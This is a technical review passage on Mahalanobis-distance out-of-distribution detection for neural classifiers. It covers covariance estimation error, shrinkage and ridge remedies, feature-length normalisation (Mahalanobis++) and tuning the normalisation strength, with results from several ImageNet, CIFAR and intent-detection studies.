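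*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) tested whether real classes differ this way. It computed a covariance matrix for each ImageNet class from the features of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and measured the distance between every pair of matrices. These distances were systematically larger than those between 1,000 random matrices that differed only by sampling noise around a common covariance. Some classes also had larger or smaller variances than average in nearly every direction. L2 normalisation can make the class covariances more alike.

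They propose a compromise in which each class has its own matrix, drawn from a prior distribution centred on the pooled matrix. Write Σ̂ for the pooled estimate, Σ̂ₖ for the estimate from the Nₖ images of class k, and ν₀ for the strength of the prior. Setting aside the uncertainty in the class mean, the expected covariance of class k is

(1 − w)Σ̂ + wΣ̂ₖ, with w = Nₖ / (Nₖ + ν₀ − D − 1).

A very large ν₀ gives the pooled matrix, and a small one gives nearly independent matrices. The method sets ν₀ from the training data, without novel examples. Linderman and Chen's team found that full matrices could still overfit when there were many features, so they also built a version that keeps only each feature's variance.

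### The size of the error

With 1,024 samples, the estimated variance along a direction chosen in advance has a standard error of about 4%. Eigenvalue estimates are less accurate because the eigenvectors are chosen using the same sample, as the directions in which it varies most and least. For example, with 512 independent features of variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the estimates from 1,024 samples range from about 0.09 to 2.9.

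The Marchenko–Pastur law gives this range. Let φ = D/n be the number of features per sample. If both numbers are large, φ is below 1 and the true covariance is the identity matrix, the estimated eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √φ)² to (1 + √φ)², with density

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πφλ),

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends. At φ = 0.5 the ends are 0.086 and 2.91.

Training points have smaller Mahalanobis distances than new points, on average, because the mean and covariance were estimated from them. Their squared distances from the fitted mean always average exactly D, whereas those of new points from the same Gaussian source average about D/(1 − φ), whatever the true covariance, as long as it has an inverse. With 512 features and φ = 0.5, the averages are 512 and about 1,024, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the training points rejects practically every new one.

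Even a small inflation can matter because distances in high dimensions vary little. The last column below gives the approximate share of new ID points that such a threshold would flag, assuming Gaussian features and measuring each point's distance from its own class mean. The intended share is 5%.

| Covariance estimate | φ | Estimated eigenvalues if all true ones are 1 | New ID points flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
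| CIFAR-100, one class, 512 features | 1.02 | some exactly 0 | no inverse |
| CIFAR-100, pooled, 512 features | 0.010 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, one class, 2,048 features | 0.41 | 0.13 to 2.69 | nearly all |
| CIFAR-10, pooled, 2,048 features | 0.041 | 0.64 to 1.45 | 41% |
| ImageNet, one class, 2,048 features | 1.6 | some exactly 0 | no inverse |
| ImageNet, pooled, 2,048 features | 0.0016 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 6% |

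Neural collapse usually widens the gap further, which is another reason to set the threshold on held-out data.

Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects the false-alarm rate but cannot restore the lost precision. Suppose novel inputs have the same covariance as ID inputs and a mean shifted in a random direction. Compared with using a known covariance, the increase in average score due to the shift is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), but the standard deviation of the scores is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ)^1.5. The gap measured in standard deviations is therefore multiplied by √(1 − φ), a loss of 29% at φ = 0.5 and 2% at φ = 0.04.

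### Simulations and CIFAR features from 2022

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc studied this instability with simulated Gaussian data in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022). They drew equal numbers of training and test points with up to 2,000 independent features of variance 1, fitted a mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the two sets' distances. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, they concluded that the detector would miss a novel input unless its unsquared distance exceeded about 62. With 20,000 training points, this limit fell to about 50. If the covariance were known, typical ID points would have a distance of about 45.

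They then added novel points whose mean was shifted by 8 units. With 5,000 training points, they judged the detector unable to tell these from ID test points. They measured separation with Welch's t statistic, the difference between two means divided by its standard error, which rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000. Most of that rise comes from the number of test points rather than a better covariance estimate, since the test set also grew tenfold, which by itself would take the statistic from 39 to 123. Converted to AUROC, the two results are roughly 71% and 75%, and even a perfectly known covariance would give only about 76%, because a shift of 8 units is hard to detect among 2,000 noisy features.

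Estimation error hurt detection much more in another simulation, which had two ID classes of 1,000 training points each. With 2,000 features, φ is 1, the worst case in the formula above. The pooled Mahalanobis score then had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the gap was much smaller. The test favoured the local outlier factor because the true covariance was the identity, so ordinary distance was already the right measure.

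Maciejewski and colleagues also compared four distances on real features, from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The diagonal version scales each feature by its own variance and ignores correlations. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| ID data against novel data | Euclidean | Diagonal, per class | Full, per class | Full, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
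| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 65.7 |

As the theory predicts, the per-class matrices gave by far the largest gap between training and test distances. Yet they beat the pooled matrix on both near-OOD tests, where Euclidean distance did best. Sampling error cannot explain why the pooled matrix did worst, since it had ten or a hundred times as much data as each per-class matrix. More likely, the classes did not share a covariance, or the directions of small variance helped little on these tests. The study used one network per ID dataset, so the order might change with another training run, and its conclusion was that none of the four is best everywhere. Each CIFAR-100 per-class matrix came from only 500 images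 with 1,664 features, so it cannot have had a true inverse, and the software must have used a substitute.

### Remedies and the small-variance directions

The simplest remedy is a ridge, which adds a constant C to every diagonal entry:

Σ_ridge = Σ̂ + C·I

Adding C to each eigenvalue λᵢ leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and makes each term yᵢ²/(λᵢ + C), so no direction can have a weight above 1/C. As C grows, the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) tried values of C from 0 to infinity on standardised features and found that C = 1 worked well for every network and dataset. However, they judged the values by AUROC on the test sets, and their main Mahalanobis features were the largest and smallest inputs to each activation layer, which are far fewer than 512. Their result is therefore weak evidence for choosing C with penultimate-layer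 features.

Many implementations add a small ridge only to keep the inversion stable. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* uses 10⁻⁵. The effect of a ridge this size depends on the scale of the features. For 768-dimensional feature vectors normalised to unit length, the average variance per feature is at most 0.0013, and the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix could well be below 10⁻⁵, so the ridge might substantially change the weights of the corresponding directions in the Mahalanobis distance.

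Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a sphere of the same total variance. With m for the average eigenvalue and α between 0 and 1,

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αm·I.

Each eigenvalue becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αm, so small ones rise and large ones fall. Apart from a constant factor, this is a ridge with C = αm/(1 − α), and it ranks inputs identically. What distinguishes the Ledoit–Wolf method is that it computes α from the data. It minimises the expected squared error between Σ_shrunk and the true covariance. With xᵢ for the n centred training vectors and ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, the estimate, capped at 1, is

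α = [(1/n²) × the sum over i of ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − Σ̂‖²] / ‖Σ̂ − m·I‖².

The numerator measures sampling noise and the denominator measures how far the estimate is from a sphere. As n grows, α tends to zero. However, α is chosen to minimize the squared error in Σ, not in its inverse. That error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while the Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the small ones, so the best α for estimating Σ may not be the best for the score.

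Using a single α also applies the same linear function to every eigenvalue. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions*, replace it with a nonlinear function estimated from all the eigenvalues. They study the comparison of one new vector with a reference sample, as in novelty detection, with φ between 0 and 1, and list OOD detection for neural classifiers among the applications. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, their method detected up to 50% more shifts than the leading alternatives on simulated and real data.

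The pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. It therefore gives enormous weight to directions in which the training data varied slightly and no weight to those in which they didn't vary at all. This is odd, because a novel input that differs from the training data only in the zero-variance directions is not detected.

Dropping small components deliberately extends that blind spot. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, keep the k largest eigenvalues and compute

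d²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_k²/λ_k.

They choose k without using novel examples. The retained directions hold 99% of the variance, or 95% if the last eigenvalue needed to reach 95% is more than 1% of the largest.

The two-class example shows what these changes do when a small variance is real:

| Covariance estimate | Variances used | Score of A | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1 and 0.04 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
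| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 0.952 and 0.088 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Ridge, C = 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.14 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Small component dropped | 1 only | 9.0 | 0 |

The first feature holds 96% of the variance, so ReMaD's rule drops the second, and B gets the same score as a class mean. If the second feature's true variance were larger than 0.04 and the estimate were too low by chance, the same changes would remove a false alarm. The detector can't distinguish these two cases using the eigenvalue alone.

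Robust estimators address a different problem, outliers among the training images. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for a large subset of the data, often about half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates Σ from that subset. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the search favours subsets that make the small eigenvalues even smaller, and it leaves fewer samples for estimating Σ. In Maciejewski and Walkowiak's simulations, which contained no outliers, this estimator widened the gap between training and test distances, even with more than five samples per feature.

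### Tests with few and many samples

These remedies make a large difference when data are scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied how chatbots can recognise requests outside the intents they were trained on. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples per intent. On the ROSTD dataset, that left 60 examples for estimating the covariance, and the AUROC was 85.0%. When they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from the full training set of about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9%, so the poor covariance estimate, rather than the features, accounted for nearly all of the loss.

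Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, although an estimated covariance matrix for 768 features has no inverse until there are more than 768 examples. This suggests that the fine-tuned features varied mainly along a few directions.

The table gives their mean AUROCs, in per cent, over 20 random training sets with five examples per intent. The shrinkage column uses a fixed α of 0.1.

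| Dataset (examples) | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents (15) | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS (25) | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD (60) | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 (750) | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

All three corrections were far better than the pseudo-inverse on the small sets, and the differences among them were well within the variation between training sets. A few dozen examples evidently provide little information about correlations among 768 features, so ignoring the correlations made detection almost no worse. With ten examples per intent on CLINC150, or 1,500 in all, the pseudo-inverse did about as well as Ledoit–Wolf, at 96.1% against 96.0%.

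The problem had been known in work on images for some years. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because the plain covariance estimate is unstable unless D is much smaller than n. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also used shrinkage in a detector of the same kind, but found that it had little effect on overall performance.

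Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *MM++* and reached the same result at ImageNet scale. They compared the plain estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage on five novel datasets, using L2-normalised features from a ViT-B/16. With all 1.28 million training images, the choice of estimate changed no AUROC by more than 0.03 points. Fitting the covariance to only 115,000 images also made almost no difference. They credit the normalisation, but the sample size is enough to explain the result, since even the smaller set has about 150 images per feature.

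Shrinkage mattered more when a single distance was computed on the penultimate-layer features combined with those of an earlier layer. The in-distribution data were ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, and the novel data were corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised the AUROC from 76.1% to 84.4% and lowered the FPR95 from 71.3% to 53.8%.

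Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of dimensions. But the two layers of this network have only 1,536 features together, and ImageNet-LT has about 115,000 images, so φ is near 0.013 and sampling error should be small. More likely, the two layers carry much of the same information, so the combined features hardly vary in some directions. The pseudo-inverse gives those directions huge weights even if the estimates are accurate, and shrinkage caps those weights. This result comes from a single novel dataset.

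Bolluyt and Comaniciu's results also suggest that limiting small-variance directions can help even when data is not scarce. They used three CLIP-type image encoders, with 512 to 768 features and no fine-tuning. With ImageNet as the ID data, dropping small-variance components raised the mean AUROC across encoders from 81.9% to 87.9% on far-OOD sets and from 69.5% to 71.8% on near-OOD sets. On the near-OOD sets, however, FPR95 changed by less than a point for each encoder. With CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a set of breast-cancer images as the ID data, AUROC changed by about a point at most.

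Bolluyt and Comaniciu's explanation is that a general-purpose encoder has many features that a particular dataset hardly uses, and the full score amplifies the noise in them. The same step could make detection worse on other networks. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the small-variance directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier carried most of the novelty signal, and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that the number of directions needed varies widely between models.

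### Adjusting the covariance for each input

All of these methods fix the covariance before any new input arrives. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, instead change it for each input. They are concerned that unusual training images inflate the variance in some directions, so novel inputs along those directions score too low.

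They first L2-normalise the features. They then take u, the part of the new vector that lies along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and subtract its outer product from the within-class covariance. With r for the difference between the new vector and a class mean, the squared distance becomes

rᵀ(Σ − uuᵀ)⁻¹r.

The detector takes the smallest Mahalanobis distance over all classes. Guo and Wang's team restrict the change to the small-variance directions to preserve the main structure of the in-distribution data.

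They argue that reducing the covariance along u makes the detector more sensitive there. The standard formula for inverting such a matrix supports this only in part. With p = uᵀΣ⁻¹u, it gives

rᵀ(Σ − uuᵀ)⁻¹r = rᵀΣ⁻¹r + (rᵀΣ⁻¹u)² / (1 − p).

If p is below 1, the adjustment raises the score, as intended. But the values of p measured on ImageNet are far above 1, which makes the last term negative, so the adjustment lowers the score. For large p, the result is close to the squared distance that remains after removing the component of r along u. Within the small-variance directions, the score then depends mostly on the angle between the input and the class mean, and not on the input's length. This may be useful, but it is not the extra sensitivity that motivated the method.

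Averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with six novel datasets each, the method had an AUROC of 94.6% with a DenseNet and 92.6% with a WideResNet, compared with 81.7% and 85.1% for the plain Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet, the gain depended almost entirely on the network. AUROC rose from 68.4% to 87.4% for a ResNet-50. Among three image transformers, it rose only from 84.0% to 85.0% for DeiT and from 87.9% to 88.1% for SwinV2-B, and stayed at 94.3% for ViT. With features from DINO, a model trained without labels, it rose from 91.6% to 91.7%.

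Much of the gain on the ResNet-50 came from normalisation. A Mahalanobis score using normalised features and a covariance that included differences between classes as well as within them reached 82.5%. Switching to the within-class covariance and adding an adjustment in all directions gave 81.9%, and restricting the adjustment to the small-variance directions gave 87.4%. On the ViT and both CIFAR DenseNets, the restriction added at most 0.6 points. Guo and colleagues did not test normalised features with a within-class covariance but no adjustment, so their experiments do not show how much the adjustment itself contributes on those networks.

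## Feature length and normalisation

The Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score implies that all images of a class have feature vectors of nearly the same length. Müller and Hein found that in many of the ImageNet networks they tested, lengths within a class vary far more than this. To correct for it, they divide every vector by its length before fitting the detector. The same step produced much of Guo and colleagues' gain on the ResNet-50.

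### Why Gaussian vectors have similar lengths

The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared features. When many features vary independently, the large and small terms roughly balance out. For 1,024 independent features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared length is 1,024 ± 45, so the length is 32 ± 0.7. Hardly any vector would be 10% longer or shorter than average.

In the general case, let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and μᵢ the part of the class mean that lies along eigenvector i. The squared length then has a mean of

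λ₁ + … + λ_D + ‖μ‖²

and a variance equal to the sum of 2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ over all i. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a squared length misses its mean by ε or more is at most this variance divided by ε².

Correlations between features weaken the effect. If all the variance lay in 50 equally strong directions around a mean of zero, lengths would vary by about 10% instead of 2%. To account for this, Müller and Hein simulated feature vectors for SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features, by sampling from the Gaussian that the detector fits to each class, with the actual means and covariance. The simulated lengths varied little. The lengths of the real training vectors varied far more, both within classes and between class averages, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Müller and Hein also compared four vision transformers that shared the ViT-B/16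 architecture but were trained differently. Lengths varied widely in three of them but not in the fourth, so architecture alone does not determine how much lengths vary.

### Short vectors pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, an image's Mahalanobis score rose strongly with the length of its feature vector, whether the image came from ImageNet or from NINCO.

To test whether length itself was responsible, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of all NINCO images by a constant, which changes their length but not their direction, and left the ImageNet vectors alone. FPR95 was 58.2% with the original vectors and zero when they were twice as long. At about half the original length, the detector accepted every NINCO image. It still accepted them all when the constant was zero, which made every NINCO vector a vector of zeros. The Mahalanobis distance from the origin to at least one class mean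 must therefore be below the detector's threshold.

A simplified class shows how this can happen. Suppose each feature vector is the class direction plus a small random deviation, all multiplied by a length that varies from image to image. The deviations are equally large in 1,000 directions at right angles to the class direction, and the squared lengths average 1. If we ignore the class direction itself, an ordinary image of length 1 scores about 1,000. Because the deviation grows in proportion to the length, the score grows with its square. The table compares ordinary images with novel ones whose deviations are twice as large relative to their length:

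| Image | Length | Score | Score after dividing by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 2,250 | 1,000 |
| Novel | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Novel | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A novel input with a short feature vector can score the same as a typical member of the class. Ordinary inputs with long feature vectors make novel inputs even harder to detect, because the threshold has to be high enough to accept most of the ordinary ones.

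The same mechanism probably explains a weakness that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023. Mahalanobis detectors often failed the 17 "unit tests" that the group published with NINCO. These tests are sets of synthetic images, such as plain colours and noise, that any detector should easily identify as novel. An image with little variation tends to produce weak activations throughout a network, and hence a short feature vector. Müller and Hein found that such images did have fairly short vectors in most of the networks they examined.

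Unlike blank images, novel photographs from NINCO often had longer feature vectors on average than ImageNet images, although earlier work had reported that novel inputs usually have shorter ones. A detector that flagged short vectors would therefore catch blank images but miss many novel photographs.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein call their method Mahalanobis++. It adds one operation to the class-conditional score:

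1. Divide each training vector by its length: ĥ = h / ‖h‖.
2. Refit the class means and the tied covariance to the normalised vectors.
3. Divide the feature vector of a new image by its length, and score it as before with the new means and covariance.

Refitting is necessary because each vector has its own divisor, so normalisation changes the shape of the data and not only its scale.

Normalisation requires no tuning, but it discards whatever information the lengths contained. This includes some of the classifier's confidence, because lengthening a vector without changing its direction widens the gaps between logits (ignoring the constants added to them). Nearest-neighbour and cosine detectors already used normalised vectors, as did Mahalanobis detectors on networks trained with normalised features. Müller and Hein showed that normalisation also helps ordinary networks pretrained without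 it.

### Do normalised features fit the model better?

The model assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance. Müller and Hein tested the first assumption with quantile plots. They subtracted the class means from the training vectors, projected the results onto a direction, scaled them to a standard deviation of 1, and plotted their quantiles against those of a normal distribution. Gaussian data would give a straight line. For SwinV2-B and the transformer DeiT3, heavy tails bent the plots away from the line at the ends. Normalisation moved the plots closer to the line in each of the three directions shown. This would be expected if varying feature lengths caused the heavy tails, since a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

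For the second assumption, they measured how far the variance of each class differs from the shared variance. With Σₖ for the covariance of class k, let

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σₖ − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

For a direction u of length 1, uᵀAu is the relative difference between the two variances after the data have been rescaled by the shared covariance. A value of 0.5 means that the class varies 50% more than the shared covariance predicts. The average of its square over all directions is

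(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (D(D + 2)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Averaging this over all classes gives the deviation score. For SwinV2-B it fell from 0.26 to 0.12 with normalisation, so the typical difference (the square root) fell from about 51% to 35%. For a DeiT3 it fell from 0.24 to 0.15. It stayed at 0.05 for a ViT trained with a recipe called augreg. Even 0.05 is much more than sampling error, which would contribute only about 0.002 with 1,280 images per class. The classes still differ in shape after normalisation, then, as Linderman and colleagues also found.

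The detector's false alarms confirm this. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet's test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, about 920 classes would have had at least one rejected image, so some classes evidently still get more than their share of false alarms.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses normalised features for tissue images and gives each class its own threshold. It measures each image's distance to the mean of the predicted class, rather than to the nearest class mean, so that the distance and the threshold always refer to the same class.

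The deviation score is more useful for comparing the same network before and after normalisation than for comparing different networks, because a network with a better fit does not always detect novel inputs better. After normalisation, a ConvNeXtV2-B (a recent convolutional network) had a deviation score of 0.18, and a ViT pretrained on images and captions had a better fit, at 0.08. The ConvNeXtV2-B still had the lower FPR95, 21.0% against 28.1%.

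### The 44-model experiment

Müller and Hein ran both versions of the score, and a range of other detectors, on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. They used two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, and three far-OOD sets. One of the competitors was ViM, which extends the softmax with an extra logit based on how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the 44 networks:

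| Detector | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | NINCO only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 58.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 69.5 | 35.1 | 61.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 53.8 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 | 54.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 23.0 | 42.9 |

Normalisation lowered FPR95 for 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the detectors on 30 of them. The gain was largest on NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked for ImageNet objects, so ImageNet objects in the test images cannot explain it. Mean AUROC over the five test sets rose from 89.1% to 91.2%.

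The nearest-neighbour detector also works on normalised vectors, but its FPR95 was 14 points higher. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ beat every cosine or nearest-neighbour method for 42 of the 44 networks. Scaling by the covariance therefore improves detection well beyond what normalisation achieves alone.

The largest gain was on a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the plain score was no better than guessing on this network. The likely reason is that contrastive training compares normalised vectors and puts little constraint on their lengths before normalisation. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, two contrastively trained ResNets also improved, with AUROCs rising from 59.0% and 64.2% to about 96.8% for both. Without the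 ImageNet ResNet-50 trained contrastively, the mean gain over the other 43 networks would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

The gains also appeared in networks without unusual training. On NINCO, FPR95 for SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. On CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%, and all eight improved. EVA02-L, a large transformer, had the lowest ImageNet average at 17.7%, compared with 19.7% for the plain score.

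Normalisation also improved results on the synthetic images, though not for every network. Müller and Hein counted a unit test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. Across the 39 networks they listed, the average number of failures fell from about 9 of the 17 tests to about 3, and the number of networks with no failures rose from 4 to 19. SwinV2-B went from 10 failures to none. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and one DeiT3 failed 15, up from 14. Short vectors cannot be the only reason these two networks fail, because normalisation removes any effect of length.

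Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier separately tested 21 detectors on 47 ImageNet networks, with eight novel datasets for each network. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 83% of cases. It was the best of all the detectors in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain score. On smaller datasets such as CIFAR, normalisation helped in 93% of cases with a VGG-13 and 61% with a fine-tuned ViT, but the normalised score rarely reached the leading group of detectors. These results support Müller and Hein's findings on ImageNet, but they don't suggest choosing Mahalanobis++ first for a small convolutional network.

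### The networks that got worse

The three exceptions among the 44 networks were a standard ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, and two ViTs trained with augreg. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for the ViT-B/16 and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the ViT-L/16.

Augreg is a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein found that the features of these two ViTs already met the assumptions of the Mahalanobis score. Their lengths varied little and had no visible relation to the score, their tails were light, and the deviation score was only 0.05. Normalisation therefore had nothing to correct, which explains why it did not help, but not why FPR95 rose by nearly three points. Perhaps the small remaining differences in length carried useful information.

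These properties are sensitive to fine-tuning. Another ViT-B/16, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights as the first but was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a different learning rate and augmentation. It classified slightly better, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but its feature lengths varied widely. The plain score had an FPR95 of 54.2% on augreg2, compared with 25.7% on the first model, and normalisation lowered the augreg2 figure to 38.2%. Müller and Hein did not establish why the original recipe produces such regular features.

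The ResNet-50 behaved differently, and they do not explain why. Normalisation lowered its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. A ResNet-101 showed the same split, with FPR95 falling from 73.1% to 58.7% on near-OOD data and rising from 27.7% to 33.4% on far-OOD data. On these two networks, feature length seems to have helped the detector recognise inputs unlike anything in ImageNet. Each network passed all the synthetic tests before normalisation and failed one afterwards.

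### Adjusting the amount of normalisation

Since some networks do better without normalisation, one could try to choose its strength for each network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* does this with an exponent β:

φ_β(h) = h / ‖h‖^β.

Dividing a feature vector h by ‖h‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖h‖^(1−β). At β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 is full normalisation. Values between 0 and 1 shrink differences in length without removing them. For example, at β = 0.5, lengths of 10 and 40 become 3.2 and 6.3. Above 1 the order of the lengths reverses, so at β = 2 the same two vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 0.025. Negative values exaggerate the original differences. The detector then refits its means and covariance as before.

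The best β between −2 and 2 varied widely between networks and novel datasets. Choosing it by FPR95 would require novel images, so the study examines whether two measurements of the ID features can guide the choice.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension, m, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius to the power m. Halving the radius leaves a quarter of the neighbours if m is 2, but only about one in a thousand if m is 10. With r₁ to r₅₀ for the distances from a feature vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, the estimate at that point is

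m = −1 / (the average of ln(rⱼ / r₅₀) over j = 1 to 50),

and the study averages it over the dataset.

The second is the slope of the within-class spectrum, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the tied covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means a few directions hold most of the variation within classes. With 768 features and a slope of −0.005, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 46 from the first eigenvalue to the last.

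Neither measurement predicted detection well by itself, but their product P = m|s| did. Among networks with unmodified features, those with a lower P tended to have a lower FPR95. The study's interpretation is that the two properties compensate for each other. On this view, detection needs compact classes when the data locally occupy few directions. With more directions, a novel input has more ways to stand out, so the classes can be looser.

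The method chooses β without using any novel images. It computes P on held-out ImageNet training images for a range of β values. As β increases, P usually rises to a peak and then falls, but sometimes it dips in the middle. The method averages P at the two ends of the range and picks the β in between whose P differs most from that average, in either direction. If there is no clear turning point, it picks the β with the highest P.

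Mean FPR95 in per cent was:

| Networks | No normalisation | Full normalisation | Chosen β | ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| All 21 transformers | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

The gain over full normalisation is less than a point in both rows. The chosen β did better than full normalisation on 13 of the 21 networks, worse on 6 and the same on 2. Three networks account for more than the whole net gain. Two of them are the augreg ViTs that full normalisation had harmed, and on these the method recovered almost all of the loss. For the ViT-B/16, FPR95 was 35.7% without normalisation, 38.7% with full normalisation and 35.8% with the chosen β. On a large EVA02 network, however, the chosen β gave 40.2%, compared with 37.0% without normalisation and 37.8% with full normalisation.

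These percentages can't be compared directly with Müller and Hein's. The same ViT-B/16 weights had a classification accuracy of 78.5% in this study and 84.5% in theirs, probably because the images were prepared differently. Full normalisation gave an increase of about three points in both studies.

### Whether geometry causes good detection

P predicts FPR95 across networks but may not determine it. The networks also differ in pretraining data, training objective and fine-tuning, any of which could affect both P and FPR95. Several networks come from the same few families, so they are not independent observations.

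The method for choosing β gives reason to doubt that a low P improves detection. Although a lower P goes with better detection across networks, the method usually selects the β with the highest P within a network, and this often works. The study acknowledges that the correlation across networks need not determine the best β within one.

It also proposes a mechanism based on r, the difference between a feature vector and its class mean. The Mahalanobis score equals ‖r‖² × W, where W is an average of 1/λᵢ over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix, weighted by the share of ‖r‖² along each eigenvector. Scores can vary between ID images because ‖r‖² varies or because W does. In one experiment, rotating the differences at random changed how much W varied but left ‖r‖ unchanged. Altering the eigenvalues also changed how much W varied, and giving every image the same weights made W constant.

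These interventions change the spread of ID scores, and their outcomes follow largely from the formula. FPR95 also depends on where novel images fall, which cannot be measured from ID features. Geometry did not reliably predict even the spread of ID scores. A formula based on m and the slope and curvature of the spectrum, with coefficients fitted separately for each network, had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the actual spread as β changed, and the correlation varied greatly between networks.

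The evidence about length is stronger. Müller and Hein rescaled the NINCO vectors, changing nothing else, and FPR95 on SwinV2-B went from 0 to 100%, so length affects the score on that network. The result does not show whether normalisation helps because it makes the features more Gaussian or simply because length no longer matters, since normalisation does both.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the best detectors for a network from eight measures of neural collapse, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the class means are spaced. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18s, where it shortlisted about eight detectors for each network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap left by the strongest single detector used for every network.

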